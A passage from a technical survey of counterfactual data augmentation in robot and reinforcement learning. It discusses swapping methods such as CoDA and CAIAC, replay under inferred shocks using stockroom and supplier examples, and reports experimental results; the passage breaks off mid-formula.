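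The cabinet's new movement, however, includes the shock from its source recording. If a draught was moving the cabinet door in the first demonstration, a strict counterfactual would apply that same draught to the closed door. The swap leaves out the draught and supplies another realistic movement, much as an intervention on the cabinet's starting position would.

This is good enough for training if shocks affect the parts independently, as Pitis and colleagues assume. It fails if one shock affects several parts at once. For example, bumping the worktop shakes both the microwave and the cabinet. Swapping the cabinet could then produce a transition in which the microwave shakes and the cabinet beside it stands still.

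### More success from the same amount of data

In most real tasks nobody has a correct mask, so Pitis and colleagues trained a neural network to supply one. The network predicts the next state, and its attention weights indicate how much information from each part goes into predicting each other part. Multiplying the weights across layers and applying a threshold gives the mask. The swapped data does not use the network's predictions.

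One test of this used a version of Pong with three parts: two paddles and a ball. The recordings came from a trained player with noise added to its actions. Since a swap can change who has scored, a second network assigned the rewards. A new policy then learned from the fixed dataset by offline reinforcement learning.

With 25,000 recorded transitions, adding one synthetic transition per real one raised the success rate from 13.2% to 43.8%. With 50,000, it rose from 22.8% to 66.6%, slightly above the 63.0% that 100,000 real transitions achieved without swaps. The gain was smaller with 250,000 transitions, where the success rate rose from 78.2% to 85.0%. The success rates are averages over ten training runs.

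The same network gave much worse results when it was used to predict new transitions rather than only to decide what to swap. With 250,000 recorded transitions, adding its predictions lowered the success rate from 78.2% to 44.2%. In this case, learning which parts influence each other was easier than predicting what they would do.

The Pong experiment measures data efficiency, meaning how well a policy performs after training on a given amount of data. The policies were tested in the same game that the recordings came from, and no misleading correlation was deliberately added to the data or reversed in the test. The policies may have improved only because they saw more varied combinations of paddles and ball, so the result does not show that swapping corrects causal confusion.

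A simple rule can sometimes replace the learned mask. In two simulated tasks, pushing a block and sliding two pucks, Pitis and colleagues treated objects as independent if they were more than 10 cm apart. This roughly doubled the data efficiency of a policy learning by trial and error. The rule misses many safe swaps, but that matters little as long as the swaps it allows are valid. In the pushing task, they also had to remove the object's position relative to the gripper from the state, because a swap would otherwise have moved the object while leaving the old relative position in the data.

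### Measuring what the action can influence

Armengol Urpí and colleagues simplify the search for influences by asking only which objects the robot's action can affect. Their method, CAIAC, gives each object j in each recorded state s a score:

C_j(s) = I(S′_j; A | S = s) = average over actions a of KL(P(S′_j | s, a) ‖ P(S′_j | s)).

Here A is the action, S′_j is the object's next state, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here the two distributions are the predictions of the object's next state with and without knowledge of the action.

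For example, suppose the gripper is holding the microwave handle, the robot is equally likely to pull or wait, and the door moves only when the robot pulls. Knowing the action then tells us whether the door moves, so the door's score is one bit. A cabinet out of reach behaves the same way under both actions, so its score is zero.

To estimate the score, a neural network predicts the object's next state for 64 random actions. The kitchen demonstrations contain mostly purposeful movements, so Armengol Urpí and colleagues added recordings of random movements to train this network. CAIAC therefore needed data beyond the original demonstrations in this test.

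An object counts as uninfluenced by the arm if its score is at or below a threshold. For each such object, the program picks another transition at random. If the object is uninfluenced there too, the program copies the object's current and next states from that transition into the original one. The arm, its action and the objects it influences stay unchanged. When a policy learns from several steps at a time, the object must be uninfluenced in all of them, and the program swaps the whole sequence to keep the frames consistent.

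If the threshold is too high, the program swaps objects that the arm is moving and creates impossible transitions, but if it is too low, the program misses valid swaps. Armengol Urpí and colleagues trained policies with various thresholds and chose the one with the highest task success. This required running policies in the simulator, which a designer with only recordings could not do. The chosen values ranged from 0.05 for pushing cubes to 2.0 for lifting them, so a value that suits one task may not suit another. A policy trained without augmentation has no threshold to tune, so tuning gives CAIAC some advantage in the comparisons.

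CAIAC assumes that objects do not affect one another. This is reasonable for kitchen cupboards and switches, most of which are fixed in place. It would be wrong for two stacked cubes, because replacing the lower one could leave the upper one hanging in the air.

CAIAC also omits CoDA's final check, because a swap may produce a state unlike anything in the recordings, and the network's influence scores are then unreliable. Armengol Urpí and colleagues prefer to accept a small share of impossible transitions. CoDA's check has a similar weakness when its mask is learned, since it also relies on a network's output for a combination that the network may never have seen.

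To test whether the kitchen swaps were physically possible, they set the simulator to the swapped starting state and replayed the recorded actions 50 times. The outcomes mostly matched the end states CAIAC constructed. The swaps also raised the share of possible object-state combinations covered by the samples from 30% to 52%, when each object's state was reduced to two categories.

### When the training correlation ends

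Unlike the Pong experiment, the main tests of CAIAC break a correlation that held during training. In one test, much like the kitchen example, the training data had about 50 demonstrations of opening the microwave, always with the sliding cabinet open, and about 50 of moving the kettle, always with it closed. During testing, the cabinet was closed for both tasks. The policy trained without augmentation could move the kettle but not open the microwave. With CAIAC, the policy opened the microwave as reliably as it moved the kettle.

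A larger test used the full set of kitchen demonstrations and evaluated one task at a time. Each object not involved in the task had a 50% chance of starting in a random state, which produced combinations not found in the demonstrations. The table gives success rates averaged over ten training runs, with 90% confidence intervals, and the share of demonstrations that begin with each task.

| Task | With CAIAC | Without augmentation | Demonstrations that begin with it |
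|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.81 ± 0.07 | 0.07 ± 0.06 | 30% |
| Microwave | 0.75 ± 0.09 | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 60% |
| Bottom burner | 0.13 ± 0.05 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 10% |
| Slide cabinet | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0% |
| Light switch | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0% |
| Hinge cabinet | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0% |

The gains for the kettle and microwave are large. Armengol Urpí and colleagues write that CAIAC did significantly better in six of seven tasks, but their table lists only six tasks. No method succeeded on the hinge cabinet task, and the gain for the light switch is one percentage point.

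The last column helps explain the failures. Each test started with the arm in its initial position, but no demonstration shows the arm going straight from there to the slide cabinet, the light switch or the hinge cabinet. CAIAC cannot supply these missing movements because it only changes the state of the kitchen around recorded arm movements.

In another test, a robot had to lift one of four cubes. For each training recording, the program picked one of five positions along an axis and gave it to all four cubes, so they always lay in a line. In the test, it picked each cube's position separately, which allows 5⁴ = 625 arrangements, only five of which are lines. Every cube had been in every position during training, so swapping could produce the missing arrangements. CAIAC reached a high success rate, while the policy without augmentation did poorly.

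Armengol Urpí and colleagues also ran a cube-pushing test without a misleading correlation. With all 20,000 recordings, policies did about equally well with and without CAIAC. With a fifth of the recordings, they did better with CAIAC. This is a gain in data efficiency, like the one in Pong. The kitchen and four-cube tests show that swaps can also help when a correlation in the training data no longer holds. All these tests were simulated, and the policies received object positions as numbers rather than camera images.

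### Objects that matter before the arm touches them

A swap can be physically possible and still make the recorded action wrong. While the arm is moving towards the kettle, its actions do not yet move the kettle, so the kettle's influence score is close to zero and CAIAC may replace the kettle with one standing somewhere else. The arm then heads for an empty burner. If this example is used for behaviour cloning with the request "move the kettle", the policy learns the wrong movement.

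The same can happen with the two-armed robot. When one arm is about to hand an object to the other, the arms are not yet touching and neither physically affects the other, so CoDA may swap one of them. But the person controlling the robot chose each arm's movement with the other arm's position in mind.

In the kitchen and four-cube tests, Armengol Urpí and colleagues avoid this problem by relabelling the goal after a swap, using a state that the altered trajectory reaches. The policy can then learn which actions lead to that state, as it can from any physically possible trajectory. Offline reinforcement learning can also use a movement toward an empty burner if the reward is recomputed, because the policy can learn that such a movement earns no reward. A designer who keeps the original instruction also needs a rule against swapping the target object.

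### Swaps for policies that use images

In *RoCoDA*, Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues (2024) apply swapping to behaviour cloning from camera images. They assume that the right action depends on only part of the state and that the rest can change freely. A program splits each demonstration into phases when the gripper opens or closes, and an expert specifies which objects depend on each other in each phase. The program then swaps independent groups of objects between demonstrations in the same phase and renders new images of the result.

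This method relies on human knowledge, whereas CoDA and CAIAC use learned influence scores. In principle, it lets the expert keep a target block together with the arm approaching it. But it requires access to the simulator's internal state, so it can't be applied directly to footage from a real camera. Tasks that involve pushing or pulling would need a different way to separate the phases.

RoCoDA combines the swaps with edits that move an object and adjust the arm's path to match. To isolate the effect of the swaps, Ameperosa and colleagues trained policies with and without them, without cropping or colour changes in either case.

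| Task | Success without swaps | Success with swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking three blocks | 58.7% ± 3.1 | 69.3% ± 1.3 |
| Assembling three pieces | 11.3% ± 0.5 | 13.7% ± 1.9 |
| Preparing coffee | 45.0% ± 1.6 | 47.0% ± 2.2 |

With only three training runs per condition, block stacking is the only task with a clear improvement. In a separate comparison, swaps raised the success rate at stacking from 10% to 30% with 200 demonstrations, and from 63% to 70% with 1,000. They lowered success on the coffee task from 9% to 4% with 50 demonstrations.

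Simpler edits may sometimes work as well as swaps. In a task where two arms pass a hammer between them, swaps raised the success rate from 39% to 71% with one camera view, but randomly resizing and cropping the images also reached 71%. With several views, the success rate was 79% without augmentation, 90% with resizing and cropping, and 94% with swaps.

Ameperosa and colleagues also tested a grocery-sorting task with unfamiliar textures and distracting objects. Policies trained without augmentation succeeded in 64.0% of trials with new textures and 22.3% with new distractors. RoCoDA raised these rates to 100% and 99.3%. But MimicGen, an earlier method that only moves objects and adjusts the arm's path, reached 99% in both conditions, so the swaps could add almost nothing. CoDA alone did worse than no augmentation, with 6.3% and 7.3%.

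Some RoCoDA policies reopened the gripper after a failed grasp and tried again, which none of the demonstrations showed. Ameperosa and colleagues take this as a sign that the policies have a deeper understanding of the task's causal structure. But the swaps also changed how far the gripper was open while the arm was moving freely, so a simpler explanation may be that the training data paired partly closed grippers during an approach with the recorded command to open.

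### Removing an object to test its influence

Better detection of influences, including those between objects, would make swapping more reliable. In *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) infer that one object influences another if the second would have behaved differently without the first. For example, removing a red ball would change a blue ball's motion if the two collided, but not if the red ball only rolled past at a distance.

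Chuck and colleagues' method trains a network to predict the next state with any chosen object left out. It then compares how probable the recorded outcome is with and without that object, and counts the object as an influence if the difference exceeds a threshold. Ideally, the training data include recordings in which different objects are missing. The physical simulations had no such recordings, so Chuck and colleagues used a procedure that simulates absence. Because testing every pair of objects takes longer, a second network learns to predict the test results directly.

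Chuck and colleagues compared their method with CoDA's approach of estimating influence from attention weights. In a simulated kitchen, their method misjudged 7.2% of cases, compared with 21.8% for attention weights. In a task where a robot pushes a block among obstacles, the error rates were 5.1% and 43.7%. Interactions made up half the test cases, so the attention-based estimates for the pushing task were only slightly better than guessing.

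These error rates do not show how many swaps would be invalid, because they combine missed influences with false alarms. A missed influence can lead to an impossible transition, while a false alarm only rules out a safe swap. Chuck and colleagues used their method to select training examples in which the robot had actually affected the target object, rather than for swapping. They discarded examples in which the object was already at its goal.

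### Swapping what does not affect the reward

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate which state variables influence the reward and swap the others between transitions. They do this to help the agent focus on the variables that matter for its task and so learn faster.

A variable with no direct influence on the reward may still depend on the action. Suppose a robot arm has to knock a ball into a goal, and the reward depends only on where the ball is. The elbow's angle has no direct influence on the reward, but the action moves the elbow, which helps to move the ball. Swapping the elbow's current and next angles with those from another recording could pair an action with a movement it would not have produced. CAIAC's influence score would prevent this swap, because the action changes the elbow's next position.

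Cao and colleagues report that their full method outperforms existing ones across 39 simulated tasks. Besides making swaps, the method gives more weight to actions that influence the reward and encourages the agent to seek control over its surroundings, so the comparison does not show how much the swaps contribute. The comparison is also meant to measure learning speed, not performance after a training correlation has ended.

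## How can a trajectory be replayed under different shocks or actions?

Swapping can only reuse movements that occurred in some recording. Replay can produce new ones with the three steps used earlier for the stiff microwave hinge: infer the shock, change one thing and run the equations forward. A stockroom makes a simple example. A shop starts the week with 20 units, orders 5, which arrive at once, and ends the week with 12. If

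next stock = stock + order − demand,

then demand was 20 + 5 − 12 = 13. Demand is the shock here. With an order of 10 and the same demand, the shop would have ended the week with 17 units. With the recorded order of 5 and a demand of 4, it would have ended with 21.

The calculation works because only one value of demand is consistent with the record. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, state that in general, with everything else fixed, each outcome must correspond to exactly one value of the shock. The replayed outcome can then be calculated with a formula that uses observed values. In the stockroom, the new closing stock is the old one plus the change in the order, 12 + 5 = 17.

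Real shops often violate this condition, because stock cannot fall below zero. If all 25 units sold, demand may have been 25 or any higher number. With an order of 10, the shop would have had 30 units to sell and ended the week with anywhere from zero to 5. As with Mouli and colleagues' product reviews, a program should sample from all the levels of demand that fit the observed sales instead of always using the most likely one.

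### Old shocks or new ones

Replaying a week with the same demand but a different order shows what that order would have achieved. This is useful for offline reinforcement learning, which can compare the rewards of the two orders. The replay adds no example for behaviour cloning to imitate, because the manager did not order 10.

Keeping the order and changing the demand shows how the same decision would have turned out under different demand. If the manager placed the order before knowing the demand, she would still have ordered 5. But the next week now starts with 21 units, and her recorded order for that week was a response to 12. Behaviour cloning therefore needs new labels from the second week on. Offline reinforcement learning can use the whole replayed sequence with the recorded orders, since it learns the value of actions from their consequences.

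Changing the actions and changing the shocks also break different correlations. Suppose the manager always placed large orders in weeks with a promotion. Replaying those weeks with small orders breaks the link between the promotion and her action, and adds a combination missing from the data. Replaying them with different demands breaks the link between the promotion and what happened next.

Breaking the second link can be a mistake. Suppose demand was 13 in every promotion week and 4 in every other week. Promotions may attract customers, or the shop may run them only before holidays, when demand would be high anyway. If a program redraws demand independently of the promotion flag, a policy trained on the new data will stop ordering extra stock for promotions. That is right if holidays explain the demand, because demand would stay at 4 during a promotion in an ordinary week. If promotions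 attract customers, the redrawn data lack a real effect and the shop will run out of stock.

As in Lin and colleagues' counterexample, both explanations produce the same data. The shop could find out which is correct by running promotions in randomly chosen weeks. A record of the holidays would also help if some promotions took place outside them and no other factor influenced both promotions and demand.

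Even if promotions have no effect on demand, drawing every week's demand from a single pool also removes the effect of holidays. A policy that takes the calendar as input would then learn to ignore it. Keeping each week's demand and flipping the promotion flag avoids this.

### Replaying episodes under a new policy

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, use replay to evaluate and improve policies. Their method, counterfactually guided policy search, needs a structural causal model and episodes recorded under an earlier policy. For each episode, the program takes four steps:

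1. Sample values of the noise terms that could have produced the recorded episode, in proportion to their probability given the recording.
2. Fix the model's noise terms at those values.
3. Replace the earlier policy with the new one.
4. Run the model.

The average total reward over many replayed episodes estimates how well the new policy would do. To improve a policy, the program collects episodes from the real environment, replays them under the policy in training and updates that policy on the results. Periodically, the improved policy takes over collecting new episodes.

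Replay can correct for a wrong belief about how common each shock is. Suppose the model's designer thinks weekly demand averages 8, but the true average is 13. Newly simulated weeks will have too little demand, while replayed weeks will have the demand inferred from the log. The designer's belief affects replay only when the log is consistent with several demand values, as in a sold-out week.

Replay does not correct a wrong equation. Suppose one in five ordered units arrives broken, but the model leaves this out. In the recorded week, only 4 of the 5 units ordered were usable, so demand was 12, but the model's estimate is 13. For an order of 10, the model predicts a closing stock of 20 + 10 − 13 = 17, when the true figure would have been 20 + 8 − 12 = 16.

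Shared shocks also make comparisons between policies less noisy. If the rewards of two plans each have variance σ² and their correlation under the same shocks is ρ, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² when each plan gets its own shocks (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026, *WhatIf*). With ρ = 0.9, a tenth as many simulated runs give the same precision. In the stockroom, as long as stock lasts, an order of 10 always leaves 5 more units than an order of 5, so the difference has no noise.

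According to *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026), Buesing and colleagues showed that simulations conditioned on logged experience can improve policy evaluation and search. Yang and colleagues caution that the method relies on a correct causal simulator. The method is meant to make better use of logged episodes, and it breaks a spurious correlation only if the designer also changes the feature or shock involved.

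### Learning the equations from recordings

Designers often have no simulator. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual-Based Data Augmentation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) presents CTRL, a method that learns the transition equation from recordings and uses it to generate counterfactual transitions. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on both the recorded and generated data.

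In one task, Lu and colleagues recorded 250 trials with random actions and trained on subsets of 50 to 250 trials. CTRL achieved the highest reward at every size, and its advantage was clearest on the small subsets. Some baselines also generated data, by applying a random action in a recorded state without the counterfactual step, so extra data alone does not explain the gain. A second version of CTRL generates separate data for groups of individuals and trains a policy for each group. On another dataset, this version outperformed existing methods, while the general version was only competitive with them.

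The first experiment measured data efficiency. Its recordings came from random actions, so no demonstrator's habits could have made an irrelevant feature correlate with the right action.

OILCA, from Sun, He and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning*, applies replay to imitation. It starts with a few expert recordings and many others of unknown quality. A neural network learns to infer an outside variable u from each transition, and a second one predicts the next state from the state, the action and u. The program then makes new examples as follows:

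1. Take an expert transition and sample a value of u that could explain it.
2. Take a different state and action from the recordings of unknown quality.
3. Calculate the next state that this state and action would produce with the sampled u.
4. Ask a policy cloned from the original expert data which action to take in that next state.
5. Add the next state and the suggested action to the expert data.

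OILCA applies an inferred shock, unchanged, to a new situation. In the stockroom example, the program might infer a demand of 13 from an expert's week and apply it to another shop's week with 30 units in stock and no order. That week would end with 17 units, and the cloned policy would suggest the next order.

To infer u, OILCA needs another recorded variable, such as the season, that changes which shocks are common. The transition equation must stay the same from season to season. Sun and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and several technical ones, unlimited data would determine the model's parameters, except for the order and scale of the components of u.

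The fourth step is the weak point because the new labels come from a policy cloned from the few expert recordings. Sun and colleagues show that if the clone's labels are wrong at a rate κ below one half, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2κ)². Raising the error rate from 10% to 40% therefore requires 16 times as many examples, and no number is enough if the labels are random (κ = 0.5).

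This analysis treats the clone's mistakes as noise that more examples can average out. That assumption fails for a clone with causal confusion, which makes the same mistake every time the spurious feature appears. If the clone learned to order more whenever it sees a promotion flag, it will also label new flagged states with larger orders, and generating more of those states will reinforce the error.

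### OILCA's scores in changed conditions

Sun and colleagues tested OILCA on CausalWorld, a set of simulated robot tasks in which designers can change physical properties one at a time. The training recordings came from three settings, which varied the stage's colour, the stage's friction or the floor's friction. The policies were trained in one range of conditions, which CausalWorld calls space A, and tested in another, space B. OILCA trains its policies with an existing imitation method, DWBC, so the table compares DWBC's scores with and without the generated examples, averaged over five training runs.

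| Task | DWBC | With OILCA's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 480 ± 19 | 977 ± 20 |
| Pushing | 298 ± 15 | 405 ± 24 |
| Picking | 366 ± 9 | 491 ± 6 |
| Pick and place | 350 ± 7 | 490 ± 12 |
| Stacking two blocks | 481 ± 10 | 832 ± 12 |
| Towers | 769 ± 25 | 995 ± 6 |
| Stacked blocks | 1,597 ± 82 | 2,618 ± 88 |
| Creative stacked blocks | 700 ± 14 | 1,348 ± 55 |
| General | 586 ± 19 | 891 ± 23 |

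The gains range from 29% for towers to 103% for reaching, and OILCA also beat the five other methods on every task. This is an out-of-distribution test in that the conditions were new. But Sun and colleagues did not pair a particular feature with the right action in training and then separate the two in the test, so the scores do not show whether OILCA corrects causal confusion.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from inferring u, because the table has no control in which the cloned policy labels the states in the other recordings directly, without replay. OILCA also had the highest score on all nine tasks in a test without changed conditions, so part of its advantage may come from having more labelled examples.

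### Two models with opposite answers

We knew the stockroom equation in advance. When a program has to learn the equations from data, different equations can fit equally well but give opposite counterfactuals. Suppose a shop chooses between two suppliers, X = 0 and X = 1. The delivery is on time (Y = 1) or late (Y = 0), and the shock U is a fair coin toss. In model A, Y = U, so the choice of supplier makes no difference. In model B, Y = U xor X, so Y equals U for supplier 0 and the opposite of U for supplier 1.

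| Coin U | Model A, supplier 0 | Model A, supplier 1 | Model B, supplier 0 | Model B, supplier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | late | late | late | on time |
| 1 | on time | on time | on time | late |

Every column contains one late delivery and one on-time delivery, so both models predict that each supplier is punctual half of the time. Even a randomised trial of the suppliers could not distinguish the models. If a recorded delivery from supplier 0 came on time, both models imply that U = 1. Model A then implies that supplier 1 would also have been on time, whereas model B implies that it would have been late.

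Both models also meet Miller and colleagues' condition, because the supplier and the outcome together reveal how the coin landed. The condition guarantees that a program with the right model can recover the shock, but it does not help to choose that model.

Yang and colleagues prove the same point for continuous outcomes. In their example, both actions have the outcome U, a normally distributed shock, under one model, and the outcomes U and −U under the other. They note that the data also don't determine how often switching actions does harm. In the supplier example, switching never does harm under model A, while under model B it makes half of the deliveries late that would have been on time.

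The supplier data are therefore enough to predict the average effect of an intervention but not a counterfactual, which requires a full structural causal model (Rawat, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, 2026).

Further assumptions can narrow the choice of model. If the coin came up 1 in 70% of tosses, both suppliers would be punctual 70% of the time under model A, but supplier 1 would be punctual 30% of the time under model B, so we could tell the two models apart from the log. OILCA's additional variable helps in a similar way, by shifting the distribution of the shocks while the equation stays the same. But the log would still fit a third model, in which each supplier has its own coin with a 70% chance of a punctual delivery. Under that model, we could infer nothing about one supplier from a recorded delivery by the other.

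### The Gumbel-max assumption

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, settle the question by assumption for outcomes that fall into categories. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i in the current state under the chosen action. The model gives each outcome the score

log p_i + g_i,

where g_i is an independent random draw from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The outcome with the highest score occurs. This procedure produces each outcome with exactly the probability p_i, so it fits the data as well as any other model with the same probabilities.

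To replay a recorded case, a program can draw sets of g values until one gives the recorded outcome the highest score. It then keeps that set, switches to the new action's probabilities, and checks which outcome scores highest.

The assumption rules out some changes of outcome. Changing the action adds log(new p_i / old p_i) to the score of outcome i. The recorded outcome had the highest score before, so another outcome can overtake it only if the new action multiplies that outcome's probability by a larger factor than the recorded outcome's. In the coin example, all probabilities stay at one half, so the recorded outcome keeps the highest score and the Gumbel-max model gives the same answers as model A.

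Suppose the old supplier is late in 50% of weeks and the new one in 20%. Under the Gumbel-max assumption, every delivery that was on time would also have been on time with the new supplier. The new supplier would therefore be late only in weeks when the old one was late, so a recorded late delivery would still have been late with probability 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If the suppliers' delays were independent, the probability would be 20%.

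Which figure is right depends on the causes of the delays. A strike at a port that both suppliers use would make them late together, as the Gumbel-max assumption implies. If they use different roads, snow that delays one may have little effect on the other. Choosing the right figure requires knowledge of the suppliers, because records of how often each one is late cannot show whether their delays share a cause.

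### When the ambiguity does no harm

If the program draws new shocks, it simulates an intervention and the ambiguity disappears. It discards the recorded delivery and tosses a new coin, so both models produce on-time deliveries half of the time for either supplier. The generated datasets follow the same distribution, so a policy trained on one has no advantage over a policy trained on the other.

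Replayed shocks can also give the right averages, provided the program replays all recorded cases. Under model B, switching from supplier 0 to supplier 1 makes the punctual half late and the late half punctual, so half are still on time. But if a designer replays only the late deliveries, to teach the policy how to avoid them, model A produces data in which supplier 1 is always late, and model B produces data in which it is always on time. Selecting recordings by their outcome therefore makes the result depend on which model the designer chose, and the recorded data give no basis for that choice.

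*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues) proves a formal version of the favourable case. It estimates how to adjust a policy by comparing the policy's recorded actions with replayed alternatives. The estimate is unbiased under any causal model that matches the true transition probabilities, if the replays follow that model exactly. The choice among such models affects only how noisy the estimate is, but a bad choice can make replay noisier than fresh simulation. In the coin example, comparing the two suppliers with a shared coin always gives a difference of zero under model A. Under model B the difference is always +1 or −1, with a variance of 1, compared with one half for fresh simulation with separate coins.

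To draw fresh shocks, the program needs the correct probabilities for each action. Yang and colleagues show that a log supplies them if it records everything the demonstrator based the action on and the demonstrator sometimes took each alternative. A shop manager might order more stock after hearing about a street festival but not record the festival in the log. Large orders then precede high demand, and a model learned from the log may treat the order as the cause, although the festival is a hidden common cause of both. Some methods infer such a cause and perturb it to generate new data, but neither replay nor fresh draws remove its influence automatically.

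### Results and protocols from 2026

Work published in 2026 extends replay to learned video models, large inventories and economic simulators. Only two of the four papers considered here report results for their main experiments, and neither of those two tests a policy on a deliberately reversed correlation.

Kim, Abbasov and colleagues train counterfactual world models, which predict how a recorded transition would have changed under a different action. An ordinary world model predicts the next state from the current state and action alone. In the browser game Chrome Dino, where a dinosaur has to jump over cacti and duck under birds, an ordinary model has to generate the next obstacles. A counterfactual model can copy them from the recording and only predict where the dinosaur would have been if it had jumped.

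If a simulator is available, it can supply training pairs of outcomes with the same shocks but different actions. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues generated counterfactual frames for Chrome Dino without such pairs. They trained an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into the next frame, and ran it backwards on a recorded frame to recover the noise. They then ran it forwards from that noise with a different action. The average pixel error for the obstacles was 2.34 with this method and 9.57 with the ordinary model alone.

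They then used the predictions for policy learning. A common training method makes an action more likely if it earned more reward than a baseline. When the baseline comes from replays with the same obstacles, a lucky run without obstacles no longer makes a poor action look good. Using learned models in both cases, policies trained this way hit 3.77% ± 1.15 of obstacles, compared with 7.89% ± 14.10 for policies whose baselines came from the ordinary world model. Their average survival time was 109.0 ± 18.9, compared with 97.5 ± 28.2. The figures cover fifteen training runs, and the wide spread in the ordinary model's collision rate suggests that a few of its runs hit far more obstacles than the rest.

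In two simpler tasks, replay helped most when random events or other agents' actions strongly influenced the reward. These experiments test how efficiently a policy learns under its training conditions.

*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) applies the stockroom idea at Amazon. Its simulator replays each product's recorded demand, prices and delivery times, and calculates the stock that would result from different orders. It uses the demand there would have been if the product had never sold out. This deals with the problem of empty shelves, but requires estimating demand for the weeks when the product was out of stock.

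The experiment tested a forecaster, not a policy. When a retailer introduces a new ordering policy, past data no longer show how many goods will arrive at its warehouses. Wang and colleagues ran the new policy in the simulator, trained a forecaster on the simulated arrivals, and compared it with the same forecaster trained on real data from earlier policies. They tested both on arrivals after two real policy changes, covering about 20,000 and 100,000 products. The table gives the average percentage error.

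| Weeks ahead | Change 1, simulated data | Change 1, past data | Change 2, simulated data | Change 2, past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 12.7 | 25.6 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 27.8 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 15.2 | 9.4 | 28.1 |
| 4–10 | 14.8 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 25.2 |

The differences for the first change are within the margins of error, which are about three points on each figure, but those for the second are much larger. This comes closer than the game experiments to a test in which a training regularity ends, because the relation between the warehouse's state and later arrivals stopped holding when the policy changed. However, Wang and colleagues did not identify which correlations had changed, and a forecaster does not act on its own predictions.

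Replaying recorded demand assumes that orders do not affect demand. Wang and colleagues could check this because the first policy change was a randomised trial. Prices and costs showed no clear difference between products under the new and old policies, but demand and delivery times showed small, statistically significant differences, so the assumption is only approximately true. Simulated sales explained 92% of the variation in real sales, but simulated orders explained only 24% of the variation in real orders. This may be because practical constraints change orders after the policy has placed them, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

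*WhatIf* describes a robot planner that infers properties such as mass and friction from a recorded push, then uses the same values to predict the outcomes of other pushes. Yang and colleagues present the mathematics and an experimental design but report no results. They propose copying a simulator's state and random seed and running different actions from that copy, which would give true counterfactuals to compare with the predictions. They would also test how hidden common causes affect the method by letting the demonstrator see information missing from the log.

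*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) proposes training a language model to set economic policy in six macroeconomic simulators. Each simulator can copy an economy and rerun it under the same shocks with a different policy or no policy. Dubey and colleagues plan to hold back whole families of shocks for testing, along with shock paths based on the pandemic and European Central Bank decisions. The policy-learning tables still contain placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how the trained model performs under unfamiliar shocks.

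The checks that Dubey and colleagues completed show how the length of a replay can affect whether an action appears to help. In a simulated recession, an interest-rate cut of magnitude 0.5 raised the economic loss from 216 to 248 over a short horizon. They caution that the cut may still help later, since monetary policy takes several quarters to work. A policy trained on short replays could learn to do nothing because the replays include the initial harm from acting but end before the benefits arrive.

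## How can a learned model generate combinations missing from the data?

CoDA can only swap parts that share no influences. Suppose a robot uses a long hook to sweep boxes across a table, and every recording shows it sweeping one box to the side and leaving another in the middle. The hook can move either box, so a mask that always counts the hook as an influence puts the hook and both boxes in one component. CoDA then has nothing useful to swap, so it can't create examples with both boxes at the side. A program that has learned how the hook moves each box can create them by starting from a state with both boxes near the side and predicting what each action would do there.

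### Choosing the states, then predicting the outcomes

Pitis, Creager and colleagues (2022), in *MoCoDA*, do this in three steps:

1. Draw states and actions from a wider distribution than the recorded one.
2. Predict the next state for each of them with a learned dynamics model.
3. Calculate the rewards for the task at hand, and train a policy on the recorded and generated transitions by offline reinforcement learning.

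The first step must be limited because the model's predictions become unreliable far from the recordings. MoCoDA sets the limits with parent sets. A parent set is the group of present-state and action variables that influence one part of the next state. For each of the two boxes, it contains the hook, the robot's action and the box itself.

MoCoDA keeps the recorded distribution of each parent set and otherwise makes the variables as independent as possible. It first draws a hook position, an action and a position for the first box from a distribution fitted to the recordings. It then draws a position for the second box based on the hook position and the action, ignoring the first box. If each box was sometimes at the side with the hook in a similar place, the generated states can have both boxes there.

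Correlations within a parent set remain in the generated data. If the mask for the kitchen always counted the arm as an influence on the cabinet, the two would share a parent set, and the cabinet would still be open in every generated reach for the microwave. The program breaks that correlation only if the mask records that the arm cannot affect the cabinet from its current position.

The method generates whole transitions with fresh shocks and never infers the shocks of a recorded case. As Pitis and colleagues point out, it therefore does not produce counterfactuals in the strict sense, despite its name. For the same reason, it avoids the ambiguity of the two supplier models.

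### How much data the model needs

Pitis and colleagues prove a guarantee for problems with finitely many states and actions and a known mask. Suppose k parts each have their own parent set, and each part has v possible next values. Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions, and b a constant. If the recordings contain at least

n ≥ b·k²·v·log(|S||A|/δ) / ε²

examples of every configuration of every parent set, then with probability at least 1 − δ the model is accurate for every state and action. Accurate here means that the predicted and true probabilities of the next states differ by at most ε in total.

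The guarantee covers unrecorded states as long as each of their parent sets occurred often enough, but it doesn't cover a box position that is missing from all the recordings.

The savings can be large. Without the structure, the standard bound on the number of recorded transitions grows with |S|²|A|. With it, the bound grows with

m·k²·(|S|²|A|/m²)^(1/k),

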